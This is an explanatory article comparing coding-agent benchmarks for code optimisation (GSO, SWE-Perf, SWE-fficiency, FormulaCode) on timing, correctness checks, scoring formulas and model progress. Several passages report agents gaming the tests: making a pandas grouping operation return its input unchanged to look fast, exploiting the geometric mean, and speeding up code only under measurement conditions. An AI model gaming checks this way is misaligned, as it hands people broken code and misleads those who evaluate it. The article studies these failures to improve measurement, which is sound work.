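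The hiring test gives an idea of how much it helps to know that more speed is available. Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped after concluding that the chip's memory bandwidth ruled out further gains. Most people reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model how few cycles were achievable, it found the technique that gets around the limit. Agents in the repository benchmarks have part of this information, namely that a speedup exists, but not how large it is.

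## Timing the code and checking that it still behaves the same

A speedup ratio is calculated from the running times of the old code, the engineer's patch and the agent's patch. A unit test for a bug fix usually gives the same result every time, but these times vary slightly from run to run, and a patch that helps on one processor may do little on another. A fast patch is also worthless if it changes what the program does. The benchmarks therefore need rules for when a measured gain counts as real and when a patch counts as correct, and their rules differ a lot.

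### Why the same program takes different times

The same program can take longer on one run than on another. The operating system may pause it to let another program use the processor, and the clock keeps running during the pause. Programs on other processor cores compete with it for access to memory. The processor keeps recently used data in its cache, a small and very fast memory, so a run's speed can depend on what ran before it. Processors also change speed to manage power, which Sehgal and colleagues list as a cause of noisy timings.

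Interruptions distort short measurements most. A 10-millisecond pause by the operating system adds about 3.6% to SWE-Perf's average test time of 0.28 seconds, but only about 0.2% to SWE-fficiency's average workload time of 4.47 seconds.

Repeating a measurement on one machine evens out this random variation, but it doesn't show how the result would differ on another processor. A patch that makes a program move less data through memory may help a lot on a processor with a small cache but hardly at all on one whose cache could already hold the data. Some code also uses instructions that not every processor has.

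### Keeping the conditions the same

All four benchmarks run each task in a container, which fixes the software but not the hardware. Ma and colleagues control the hardware most carefully. They evaluate several tasks at once on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. To keep the tasks from disturbing each other, they give each one four virtual processors on physical cores that no other task uses, at most 16 GB of memory, and the bank of memory attached to those cores. The container management software runs on separate cores. They also build every container in advance, because installing packages during a measurement would slow down the other tasks.

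SWE-Perf gives each container one core during the first search for candidates, and five cores for the final checks and for evaluating models. It times the old code again whenever it evaluates a patch, instead of reusing times from the benchmark's construction, so both measurements come from the same machine in the same state.

The teams disagree about warm-up runs. The first run of a program is often slow because the computer still has to load files and fill its caches. He and colleagues run three tests before each measurement so that they don't time this slow first run. Ma and colleagues add no warm-up and keep one only if the engineer's timing script included it. They argue that maintainers accepted the patch based on that script, so timing the code differently would change what the engineer achieved. Consistent with this, they use a standard Python timing module that contributors to these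 libraries already use.

He and colleagues also run each test 20 times and discard outliers. They find the range that contains the middle half of the timings and drop any timing that falls outside it by more than the range's width. If the middle half lies between 270 and 290 milliseconds, they drop any timing below 250 or above 310.

The construction of SWE-Perf suggests how misleading a few runs can be. Each candidate had a test that seemed at least 30% faster over three runs. SWE-Perf then measured the candidates over 20 runs, with a warm-up and outlier removal, and more than 90% of them had no test with a reliable gain of at least 5%. The second round also used five cores instead of one, which may explain some of the difference, but most of the 30% gains were probably noise.

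### How large a gain has to be

GSO's rule is the simplest. The engineer's patch must make each of a task's selected tests at least 1.2× as fast, according to Chen and colleagues' comparison of the benchmarks, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* GSO lowers the threshold to 1.1× for tasks with few tests.

SWE-Perf uses the Mann–Whitney statistical test, which compares every timing of the old code with every timing of the new code and counts the pairs in which the new code was faster. It then calculates how likely such a lopsided count would be if the patch made no difference. With 20 timings of each version, there are 400 pairs, and if the patch has no effect, the new code should be faster in about 200 of them. Because the test uses only the order of the timings, one extremely slow run has little influence.

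This statistical test shows whether there is a gain, but He and colleagues also check that the gain is large enough. They reduce all the old timings by 1%, then 2%, and so on, repeating the test until the new code is no longer significantly faster. The largest reduction at which the new code is still significantly faster is its minimum gain, which has to exceed 5%. If a patch cuts the running time from 100 milliseconds to 90, the minimum gain will be somewhat below 10%, and lower the more the timings vary. He and colleagues accept a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, which is a lenient threshold.

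Sehgal and colleagues set a limit of 0.2% for FormulaCode, following the default of the timing tool asv. If a workload has too few timings for the test to reach that level, asv calculates separate 99% confidence intervals for the old and new code and reports a difference only if the intervals don't overlap.

But a FormulaCode task has about 265 workloads on average, and only one of them needs to get significantly faster. Each workload has about a 0.1% chance of showing a false speedup, since half of all false alarms would look like slowdowns. If the workloads were independent, a useless patch would be accepted as a task about 23% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues checked for this with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which removed 35 of the 957 tasks and none of the 108 used to test models. Few useless patches were accepted, presumably because most of the candidates were real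 optimisations that sped up several workloads.

In SWE-fficiency, a workload qualifies only if its average running time falls by more than twice the standard deviation of the new timings. If the patched workload averages 50 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2, the old code must have averaged more than 54. The rule doesn't account for variation in the old timings and sets no minimum speedup, so a workload with very steady timings could qualify with a speedup of 1% or 2%.

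The same patch can pass one rule and fail another. The patch that cuts a test from 100 milliseconds to 90, a speedup of 1.11×, would fail GSO's rule unless the fallback applied. It would probably pass SWE-Perf's rule, and it would pass SWE-fficiency's if the standard deviation was below 5 milliseconds.

### Whether the patch still gives the right results

GSO's model-written timing scripts also check that the patched code produces the same output as the old code. This check requires no existing tests and covers exactly the operation the agent has to speed up. It can't detect mistakes on inputs the script doesn't contain, or in parts of the output it doesn't compare, as in the string-replacement test described earlier. Shetty and colleagues found that some of their generated tests missed edge cases or covered only a small part of the possible inputs, so they added tests with more varied data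 or dropped the affected tasks.

The other approach is to run the project's own tests. These contain years of developers' knowledge about what can go wrong, including odd cases that someone writing a timing script would probably miss. But a large library has too many tests to run all of them for every patch, so someone has to select the relevant ones.

Ma and colleagues use the tests that exercise the engineer's change. A test is relevant if it touches the lines, functions, classes or modules that the engineer edited. They identify relevant tests from their record of the lines each test executes, ignoring lines that run only because a test imports a file. They also follow references through the code to find tests that reach the change indirectly. About 74% of tasks have more than 1,000 relevant tests, and over 90% have more than 100. They ran the tests ten times to remove flaky ones, which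 can pass or fail on the same code and would penalise a correct patch at random.

SWE-fficiency depends entirely on these tests, because its timing scripts don't check the output. In pandas, one common operation splits a table into groups and applies a function to each. Ma and colleagues saw agents speed up a workload by making this operation return the original table unchanged, and the timing script still ran without errors.

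A test can execute a line without checking its result, so even thousands of tests may miss an error. Ma and colleagues also select tests based on the code the engineer changed, reasoning that a test that never runs that code can't reveal a fault in it. That is true of the engineer's change, but an agent may edit a different part of the library, and the tests for that part may not be on the list. Including whole modules helps when the agent works in the same file as the engineer, but when it works in another file, the check is probably weaker than you would expect from the number of tests.

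SWE-Perf has the weakest check. It counts a patch as correct if the patch passes the tests used for timing, about eight per task. In a project as thoroughly tested as xarray, a patch could break nearly all the other tests without affecting its score. The agent can't easily exploit this because it doesn't see which tests count, but it could still break something by accident.

FormulaCode combines the two approaches. It runs the project's unit tests, which Sehgal and colleagues validated by hand for the 108 tasks they tested models on. It also automatically compares the workloads' return values with saved ones. This comparison catches some errors that the unit tests miss, if the workload returns something informative.

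In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that no set of tests is sufficient. Their benchmark has 12 tasks, each with a working but deliberately slow program. They use hidden tests, and when a speedup looks suspicious, people also read the code and the agent's actions. A patch can give correct outputs but run faster only under the measurement conditions. Reading patches is feasible for 12 tasks but would take far longer for 498.

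### Running the engineers' patches again on other machines

Each benchmark's team applied its inclusion rules on its own machines when it built the benchmark. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of whether the engineers' patches would still qualify on other machines. They ran all 740 reference patches from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, or 12 runs per patch. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, like the machines on which GSO and SWE-fficiency were first evaluated. Two of the machine types had Intel processors and two had AMD processors, and Google introduced the four types between 2019 and 2025.

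Nearly all the tasks still ran. Two SWE-Perf tasks failed because their containers lacked software they needed. Four GSO tasks failed on at least one machine, each for a different reason: a missing data file, an image that couldn't be decoded, an instruction that the processor didn't support, and an output that didn't match the saved one. In the last case, the engineer's own patch failed GSO's correctness check.

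Chen and colleagues then applied two standards. The looser one requires only that the patched code ran faster than the old code in all 12 replays. The stricter one requires that the patch met its benchmark's own inclusion rule in all 12, and tasks that meet it are called replay-valid.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code in every replay | Met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays (percentage points) |
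|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 (89%) | 39 (38%) | −54.20% | 3.81 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 (34%) | 11 (8%) | −0.03% | 1.41 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 (94%) | 411 (83%) | −56.04% | 2.41 |

Most GSO tasks fail the stricter standard, with 39 passing, but only 11 fail the looser one, including the four that couldn't run everywhere. The low pass count is more likely due to GSO's rule than to weak patches from the engineers, since the median patch cuts running time by more than half. The rule applies to every selected test, so a task fails if a single test drops from 1.2× to 1.19× in a single replay.

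Requiring 12 successes out of 12 is demanding in any case. A task with an independent 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may undercount usable tasks, but they chose it to get a reliable set for their other analyses, which include counting the tasks that agents have already solved.

SWE-Perf does badly by either standard, which Chen and colleagues attribute to small gains rather than unusually noisy measurements. Its results varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but the median change in running time was only 0.03%, and the change was within five percentage points of zero for 101 of the 138 tasks that ran. The typical variation is less than a tenth of the typical gain in GSO and SWE-fficiency, but about 43 times the typical gain in SWE-Perf.

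The comparison mixes two measures. For GSO and SWE-fficiency, Chen and colleagues calculated the change directly from the speedup. For SWE-Perf, they used the benchmark's own measure, the minimum gain, which is zero whenever the Mann–Whitney test shows no significant difference. A patch with a real gain of 3% and scattered timings would score zero in one replay and again in the next, which makes the results look steady. So the figures probably understate both the gains and the noise in SWE-Perf. Still, a typical patch with a large gain would have shown up in this measure too, so the main explanation seems right.

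The median of 0.03% is far below the average gain of 10.9% that He and colleagues report for the same patches. This is partly because a few patches have large gains, up to 87.8% in SWE-Perf, which raise the average much more than the median. Selection probably explains some of the rest. He and colleagues searched thousands of pull requests for tests that ran faster, and such a search also picks up lucky measurements that don't repeat.

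### Which claims of stability hold up

He et al. describe SWE-Perf's gains as stable, but the replay contradicts this for most of the tasks. A model that fails to speed up the code in one of these tasks may only have failed to reproduce a gain that was never reliable. SWE-Perf's results are therefore weak evidence about how any model compares with engineers.

Shetty and colleagues claim that GSO's score is independent of the machine. Timing both patches on the same hardware cancels out anything that speeds them up equally, but not a larger cache that helps one patch more than the other. They found the same score on three machines, with 16, 32 and 64 cores. But models at the time solved fewer than 5% of tasks on a single attempt, so probably few patches were close enough to the pass mark for a change of machine to matter.

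The replay compares the engineers' patches with the old code, not with agents' patches, so it doesn't test this claim directly. It shows that a few GSO tasks can't run on every machine, and that many of the gains fall below GSO's own minimum on at least one machine. The claim is still a reason to prefer relative scores to raw speedups, but it doesn't guarantee that a given patch will get the same result on every machine. Sehgal and colleagues make a more cautious claim for FormulaCode, which they ran on one type of Amazon machine. They say that comparing with the engineer's patch makes results more robust to hardware differences, but that whether the results carry over to other platforms is an open question.

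SWE-fficiency's claim is narrower and better supported. Ma and colleagues report that scores vary by less than 0.5% between measurements on their fixed hardware. They timed the engineers' patches and those of three models three times each, and the engineers' overall scores were 1.000, 0.999 and 1.003. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest and lowest scores differ by 0.7%, but the standard deviation is below 0.5%. In the replay, 83% of the tasks remained valid on other processors, which Ma and colleagues hadn't claimed.

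However, the 0.5% applies to a score for the whole benchmark, and individual tasks can vary much more. The scores in this experiment also differ from the main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 0.048 here, compared with 0.024 in the main results, and GPT-5 mini scores 0.021, compared with 0.039. These differences are far larger than the timing noise, probably because the experiment used different patches or an earlier version of the evaluation.

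Ma and colleagues conclude that differences in rank between models reflect ability and not measurement noise. They are probably right about the noise, but they timed the same patches again instead of having the agents write new ones, so they didn't measure how much results vary between attempts. That variation could be large. In a small side experiment by Cui and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 started the same task twice, and its first sessions ended with speedups of 10.76× and 7.78×. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reached 1.65× and 2.39× on another task. Cui and colleagues advise readers to treat their single-run results as snapshots and not as stable rankings. SWE-fficiency averages over many more tasks, which should even out much of this variation, but it also uses one attempt per task. When two models there differ by only a few percent, a second set of attempts might well reverse their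 order.

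## How running times become a score

To turn running times into a score, a benchmark's designers must decide how to combine the tests within a task, how to compare the agent's result with the engineer's, and how to combine the tasks. These decisions strongly affect the final score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 on SWE-fficiency, although its patch for the median task was 98.6% as fast as the engineer's.

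### Combining several tests into one speedup

A GSO task has several timing scripts, and a patch may speed up some and slow down others. If one script runs 1,000 times as fast and another takes ten times as long, the speedups are 1,000 and 0.1, and their ordinary average is about 500. The geometric mean, the usual choice in earlier work, multiplies the n speedups and takes the nth root. Here it is √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10, a high score for a patch that made one script ten times slower. Shetty and colleagues rejected the geometric mean because they saw agents write patches that could exploit this weakness.

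They use the harmonic mean instead:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the speedups on the n tests. In the example, S is 2 / (0.001 + 10), or about 0.2. Each 1/s is a test's new running time as a multiple of its old one, so the harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of these multiples. Slowdowns count for much more than speedups because a slowdown can raise a multiple without limit, while a speedup can only lower it towards zero.

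Shetty and colleagues also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results. They rejected it because it would penalise a patch for a huge gain on one test even if no other test became slower.

Sehgal and colleagues use the geometric mean for FormulaCode, where a task has about 265 workloads on average. With that many, a single extreme result has little influence. If one workload runs 1,000 times as fast and the other 264 don't change, the overall speedup is only 1.026×. But the mean can also hide a serious slowdown, since one workload that takes ten times as long lowers the overall speedup by less than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore also report how each agent did on its worst workload in each task.

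### A pass mark

In GSO's formula, each s is the engineer's running time divided by the agent's. A patch passes if its output is correct and S is at least p, which is normally 0.95. At 0.95, the agent's code may take up to about 5.3% longer than the engineer's, averaged over the tests. For example, if it takes 20% less time on one test and 30% more on another, the average is 5% more, so S is 0.952 and the patch just passes.

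The benchmark's score is the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts passes:

Opt_p@K = (tasks with at least one pass in K attempts) / (all tasks)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes GSO's results, describes the score as a percentage of trials, but the formula counts tasks. The main score, Opt@1, allows one attempt per task and requires the patch to reach at least 95% of the engineer's speed. Each of the 102 tasks is worth 0.98 percentage points. A patch that reaches 94% of the engineer's speed gets no credit, just like one that crashes, and a patch ten times as fast as the engineer's gets the same credit as one that matches it.

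A pass mark gives every task the same weight, so one very large speedup can't make up for many failures, and a terrible failure lowers the score no more than a near miss. Shetty and colleagues keep raw speedups as a secondary measure because the features of a particular task can distort them.

GSO's leaderboard also shows results for other values of p, which it calls "a knob for difficulty". At p = 0, a patch only has to be correct. In the original experiments, Claude 4.0 passed 70% of tasks at that setting and o4-mini passed 45%, while at p = 0.95 every model passed fewer than 5%. Lower values of p can therefore separate models that score about the same at the standard value of 0.95.

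### Average gains

He and colleagues report three figures for SWE-Perf instead of one. "Apply" is the share of patches that fit into the original code without conflicts. "Correctness" is the share of tasks on which the patched code passes all the timed tests. "Performance" uses the minimum gain described earlier, the largest cut in running time that the timings reliably support:

Performance = average over tasks of (average minimum gain over the task's tests)

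Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands scored 87.86% for Apply, 77.86% for Correctness and 2.26% for Performance. The engineers' patches scored 10.85% for Performance. Failed patches count as zero, so Performance combines how often the agent succeeds with how much it gains when it does. Dividing the agent's 2.26% by its 77.86% share of correct patches gives an average gain of about 2.9% per correct patch. The separate figures are useful because a model can be correct more often but gain less. When He and colleagues gave models the relevant files, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 83.57% of tasks and scored 1.48% for Performance, while Claude Sonnet 4 was correct on 70.00% but scored 1.76%.

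This measure does not penalize slowdowns, because the score starts at zero and only gains can change it. A patch that doubles the running time gets the same zero as one that does nothing. Large speedups also get similar scores, because a 10× speedup saves 90% of the time and a 100× speedup saves 99%.

FormulaCode's main measure is the advantage, which is the agent's speedup minus the engineer's. If the patch fails the correctness tests on a workload, the agent's speedup there counts as 1, as if it had changed nothing. An advantage of zero means the agent matched the engineer's speedup, as it would if it had memorised the engineer's patch.

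Advantage and speedup can rank agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall speedup in a scaffold called Terminus 2 (1.099×) than in OpenHands (1.054×), but a lower advantage (−0.041 versus −0.011). Sehgal and colleagues explain that large gains on easy tasks raise the overall speedup, but advantage subtracts the engineers' gains, which were usually large on those tasks too. Subtraction alone can't explain the reversal, because subtracting the engineers' overall speedup of 1.104× from both figures would still put Terminus 2 ahead. The two measures must also average over tasks in different ways.

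Sehgal and colleagues also divide the advantage by the cost of running the agent. When the advantage is negative, a higher cost improves the score. An advantage of −0.04 becomes −0.04 for an agent that cost $1 to run and −0.004 for one that cost $10. All seven agents they tested had negative advantages, so their finding that higher-priced models do best after adjusting for cost is hard to interpret.

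### SWE-fficiency's average of ratios

SWE-fficiency gives each task its speedup ratio (SR). Both speedups in the ratio start from the same old running time, which cancels out, so SR is also the engineer's running time divided by the agent's. Ma and colleagues combine the N tasks with a harmonic mean, counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001:

Score = N / (sum over tasks of 1 / max(SR, 0.001))

Ma and colleagues call the harmonic mean the most appropriate average for speedup ratios, citing research on measuring computer performance. If each of the 498 workloads were repeated until it took one minute with the engineer's patch, the engineers' total would be 498 minutes, and the score would be 498 divided by the agent's total in minutes for the same runs. The score therefore compares total running times, which an ordinary average of the ratios does not. An ordinary average would also give too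 much credit to an agent that did nothing. The harmonic mean of the engineers' speedups is 2.64×, so unchanged code would have an average ratio of 1 / 2.64, or about 0.38.

However, a few very slow workloads can take up most of the total. Suppose an agent matches the engineer on 497 tasks and has a ratio of 0.001 on the last one. Its total is 497 + 1,000 = 1,497 minutes, and its score is 498 / 1,497, or about 0.33. Even if its patches cut the running times of the other 497 tasks to zero, its score would still be below 0.5.

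Falling behind the engineer lowers the score much more than beating the engineer raises it. If the engineer's version takes one minute, a ratio of 2 saves half a minute, a ratio of 10 saves 0.9 minutes, and no patch can save more than one minute. But a ratio of 0.01 adds 99 minutes, and a ratio of 0.001 adds 999. Ma and colleagues set the floor at 0.001 to keep near-zero ratios from dominating the score, but that is too low to prevent it in a benchmark of 498 tasks.

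A patch that breaks a test counts as no speedup, so its ratio is 1 divided by the engineer's speedup, again with a minimum of 0.001. The penalty for breaking the library therefore grows with the engineer's speedup. On the pandas dictionary conversion, where the engineer reached 1.38×, a broken patch would get 0.72. That is higher than the 0.11 Claude 3.7 Sonnet got on the Arrow comparison for a working patch that more than doubled the speed. The penalty is largest on tasks where the engineer made the code at least a thousand times faster, because a failure there counts as the full 1,000 minutes.

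The differences between the four benchmarks are easiest to see on a single task. Suppose the task has one test, and the engineer made it twice as fast:

| Agent's patch | GSO | SWE-Perf (minimum gain) | FormulaCode (advantage) | SWE-fficiency (SR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the test | Fail | 0% | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5× speedup | Fail | Up to 33% | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2× speedup | Pass | Up to 50% | 0 | 1 |
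| 4× speedup | Pass | Up to 75% | +2 | 2 |

### What a score of 0.225 means

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.225 corresponds to a total of about 2,200 minutes, compared with 498 for the engineers. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and colleagues calculated how much each task contributes to such totals. One task, on which Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134, accounts for 33.6% of its total. The ratio would be this low if the engineer had made the code about 750 times as fast and the model's patch had failed or made no difference. If Opus 4.5 had matched the engineer on that one task, its score would have been about 0.34.

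Opus 4.5's median ratio is 0.986, so on a typical task it came within about 1.4% of the engineer's speed. It beat the engineer on 212 of the 498 tasks. Ma and colleagues write that agents on average achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup. That is correct for the harmonic mean, but it doesn't describe the typical task.

The median has its own weaknesses. It would hardly change if Opus 4.5's 200 worst patches had all broken the library. An agent that does nothing would also get a median ratio of about 0.44, because the median engineer's patch in SWE-fficiency cuts running time by 56%. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's median of 0.497 is barely better than leaving the code alone, while Opus 4.5's is close to parity with the engineers.

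### How much the rankings depend on the formula

Eight models that ran in OpenHands appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. Chen and colleagues found that the two leaderboards differ on which model is better in 9 of the 28 pairs these models form. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency.

| Model | GSO, Opt@1 (rank) | SWE-fficiency score (rank) | Score with a floor of 0.5 (rank) | Median SR | Tasks with SR above 1 |
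|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 | 185 |
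| GPT-5 | 6.86% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 | 38 |

Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency patches with a GSO-style pass mark to separate the effect of the formula from that of the tasks. The number of pairs in disagreement with GSO fell from 9 to 6. So the formula explains some of the disagreement, but the tasks matter too. When they applied SWE-fficiency's formula to the GSO results, the disagreement with SWE-fficiency rose to 11 pairs, which suggests that the harmonic formula is very sensitive to a few results. With only eight models, some of these changes could be due to chance.

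The score is sensitive because, depending on the model, the worst ten of the 498 tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the total that determines it. GPT-5.2 has a higher median ratio than GPT-5, beats the engineer on more tasks, and fails the tests on 11% of tasks, compared with 18% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still ranks higher, which must be because GPT-5.2 had very low ratios on a small number of tasks.

This concentration may also explain why the three models in SWE-fficiency's experiment on timing noise rank in the opposite order from the main results. If the experiment used different patches from the main results, different outcomes on a few heavily weighted tasks could have been enough to reverse the ranking.

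Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so a task can add at most one extra minute, about as much as the best possible patch can save. Six of the eight models changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs switched order. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 moved ahead of Opus 4.5, and the ranking became more similar to the order by median ratio. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the right value, and it would be a poor choice for some purposes because a patch that reaches half the engineer's speed would count the same as one that reaches a hundredth of it, and no model could score below 0.5.

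### Which question each score answers

GSO's Opt@1 measures how often a single attempt is about as good as the engineer's patch. It suits a reader who wants to know whether an agent could replace the engineer on a given task and has no use for a patch that falls short.

Ma and colleagues chose a score without a ceiling because they expect percentages to be uninformative for much of the time a benchmark is in use. Models bunch together near 0% when the tasks are too hard and near 100% once they routinely pass, whereas a ratio can keep rising after models overtake the engineers. Models did bunch together on GSO in 2025, though changing p helps. But the harmonic mean removes much of the advantage of having no ceiling. A model with a ratio of 0.001 on even one task can't reach an overall score of 0.5, however far it surpasses the engineers on the rest.

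SWE-fficiency's score is better suited to questions about the worst cases. It measures how much longer a set of workloads would take with the agent's patches than with the engineers', if each workload took the same time with the engineer's patch. A company that relied on an agent to optimise hundreds of services might care about this, because missing a single thousandfold improvement could cost it more than many small shortfalls. The median ratio and the share of patches that fail are better guides to how the agent will do on the next ordinary task.

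SWE-Perf's Performance figure estimates the average share of running time an agent reliably saves, with failures counted as zero. FormulaCode's advantage shows whether an agent improves a project's whole collection of workloads more or less than the engineer did. This matters to a maintainer who serves many kinds of users.

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a score that suits its intended use and publishing each task's weight in that score. Readers could then see whether a model's lead comes from hundreds of tasks or from two or three.

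## How close models have come to the engineers' patches

In the newest published results for GSO, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the engineers on 45 of the 102 tasks, or 44%. When Shetty and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2025, the best model solved fewer than 5%. On SWE-fficiency, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each beat the engineer on about 52% of tasks. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 don't seem to have available scores on any of the four benchmarks, so the published results probably understate what current agents can do.

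### GSO since May 2025

Shetty and colleagues' first runs used OpenHands. With one attempt per task, Claude 4.0 solved the most tasks, just under 5%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved none. Allowing ten attempts helped, but o4-mini and Claude still solved fewer than 20% of tasks, even though only one attempt had to pass.

Scores rose only slightly over the next few months. GSO's summer 2025 update put OpenAI's o3 first, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but described the results as close. The team also reported that open models such as Qwen and Kimi were keeping up with the leading closed ones. Kimi K2 had solved five of the 102 tasks and GPT-5 seven, a difference too small to mean much. On SWE-fficiency, a slightly later version of Kimi K2 beat the engineer on 19% of tasks, compared with 46% for GPT-5. GSO was probably too hard in mid-2025 to show the gap between the two models.

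The first big jump came at the end of 2025. According to GSO's winter 2025 update, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro came second. The team thought the new models explored more ideas early on and considered an algorithm's complexity before committing to it. By April 2026, Opus 4.6 had solved 42 tasks, compared with 27 for Opus 4.5.

| Score public by | Model | Tasks solved (of 102) | Opt@1 |
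|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4.0 | 5 or fewer | Under 5% |
| Summer 2025 | o3 | 12 or fewer | At most 11.8% |
| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 | 6.9% |
| Winter 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 18.6% |
| Winter 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 26.5% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 27.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 41.2% |
| 2026, month unknown | GPT-5.5 | 41 | 40.2% |
| 2026, month unknown | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 44.1% |

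The scores up to April 2026 all come from runs in OpenHands. The last two, from an undated Stanford table of Shetty and colleagues' task-by-task results, probably do too. The table's percentages leave out tasks with no recorded result, which inflates some models' scores. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 28 of the 87 tasks with a result, so the table gives it 32.2%, while its official score is 27.5%. Counting the missing tasks as unsolved reproduces the official score for all eight models that have both figures, so scores converted this way should be comparable with the official ones. For o3, the conversion gives only an upper limit, because several counts of solved tasks would produce the table's 12.5%.

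The top three models solved 45, 42 and 41 of the 102 tasks, scores too close to rank. A score near 44% on 102 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is larger than the gap between first and third place. The rise from 27 solved tasks with Opus 4.5 to 42 with Opus 4.6 is much less likely to be chance.

How much a model reasons also affects its score. GPT-5.4 solved 26 tasks at its "high" reasoning setting and 32 at the higher "xhigh" setting. In the Stanford table, Opus 4.6 solved 42 tasks in the entry labeled "high" and at most 34 in the entry without that label. Some of the rise in GSO scores may therefore come from longer reasoning by similar models. The scores also count some patches that exploit the test, and GSO's leaderboard gives corrected scores in a separate column.

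### What forecasters expected for 2026

GSO was one of the benchmarks in a survey about AI progress in 2026, which Eli Lifland and the website AI Digest announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey closed in late January 2026. The combined forecast for GSO doesn't seem to be public, but traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the same question. They predicted the highest exploit-corrected Opt@1 score on the GSO leaderboard on December 31, 2026.

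In February 2026, the prices in Manifold's *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?* implied the following probabilities:

| Best corrected score at the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 30% | 2% |
| 30–40% | 7% |
| 40–50% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 16% |
| 60–70% | 20% |
| 70–80% | 21% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 9% |

The median was about 66%. A month later, the chance of a score below 50% had fallen from 21% to 19%, according to Manifold.

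Opus 4.7's 44% is well below that median, and the corrected score can't be higher. It is too early to tell whether progress was slower than the traders expected, because the newest models have no public score and a model released in 2026 can still count if someone tests it after the end of the year. The market also has rules that the leaderboard doesn't. For example, an AI system counts only if the computing it uses to solve a task costs no more than a person's wages for the same work.

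The market had only about a dozen traders, so it is weak evidence of what informed people expected. Lifland reports that the combined forecasts in the previous year's survey were about right on benchmarks, but those forecasts came from hundreds of people.

### What happened to the patches in SWE-fficiency

In Ma and colleagues' first results, from November 2025, no agent reached 0.15 times the expert speedup. By February 2026, they reported that the best agents reached just under 0.23 times. In the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score at 0.225, followed by GPT-5 at 0.157 and GPT-5.2 at 0.148. All fifteen models ran in OpenHands.

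A few very bad results pull these averages down, so it's more informative to look at what happened to the individual patches. Nine of the models are listed here, roughly in order of release:

| Model | Faster than the engineer's | Faster than the old code, but not the engineer's | Correct, but slower than the old code | Broke tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 33% | 11% | 35% |
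| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | 43% | 4% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 32% | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 30% | 12% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 44% | 5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 36% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 47% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 34% | 3% | 11% |

Models improved a lot during 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke tests on 40% of tasks and beat the engineer on 8%. Gemini 3 Pro, released the same year, broke tests on 14% and beat the engineer on 47%. Opus 4.5 was the most dependable model, with 90% of its patches both correct and faster than the old code. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 86% but beat the engineer on more tasks than Opus 4.5 did.

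Ma and colleagues write that most correct patches are still slower than the expert's. This is true of most of the fifteen models, including Opus 4.5, which beat the engineer with 43 of every 91 correct patches, but not of GPT-5.2 (52 of 89), GPT-5 (46 of 82) or Gemini 3 Pro (47 of 86). Their results show that seven models beat the expert with correct patches in more than a quarter of their solutions, though they write that only three did.

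An agent can beat the engineer without finding a better optimisation. Measured times vary slightly, so an agent that wrote exactly the engineer's patch would come out ahead about half the time. The median speedup ratio was 1.004 for GPT-5.2 and 0.993 for Gemini 3 Pro, so many patches may lie close to a ratio of 1. It is fairer to describe those patches as "about as fast as the engineer's" than as "faster" or "slower".

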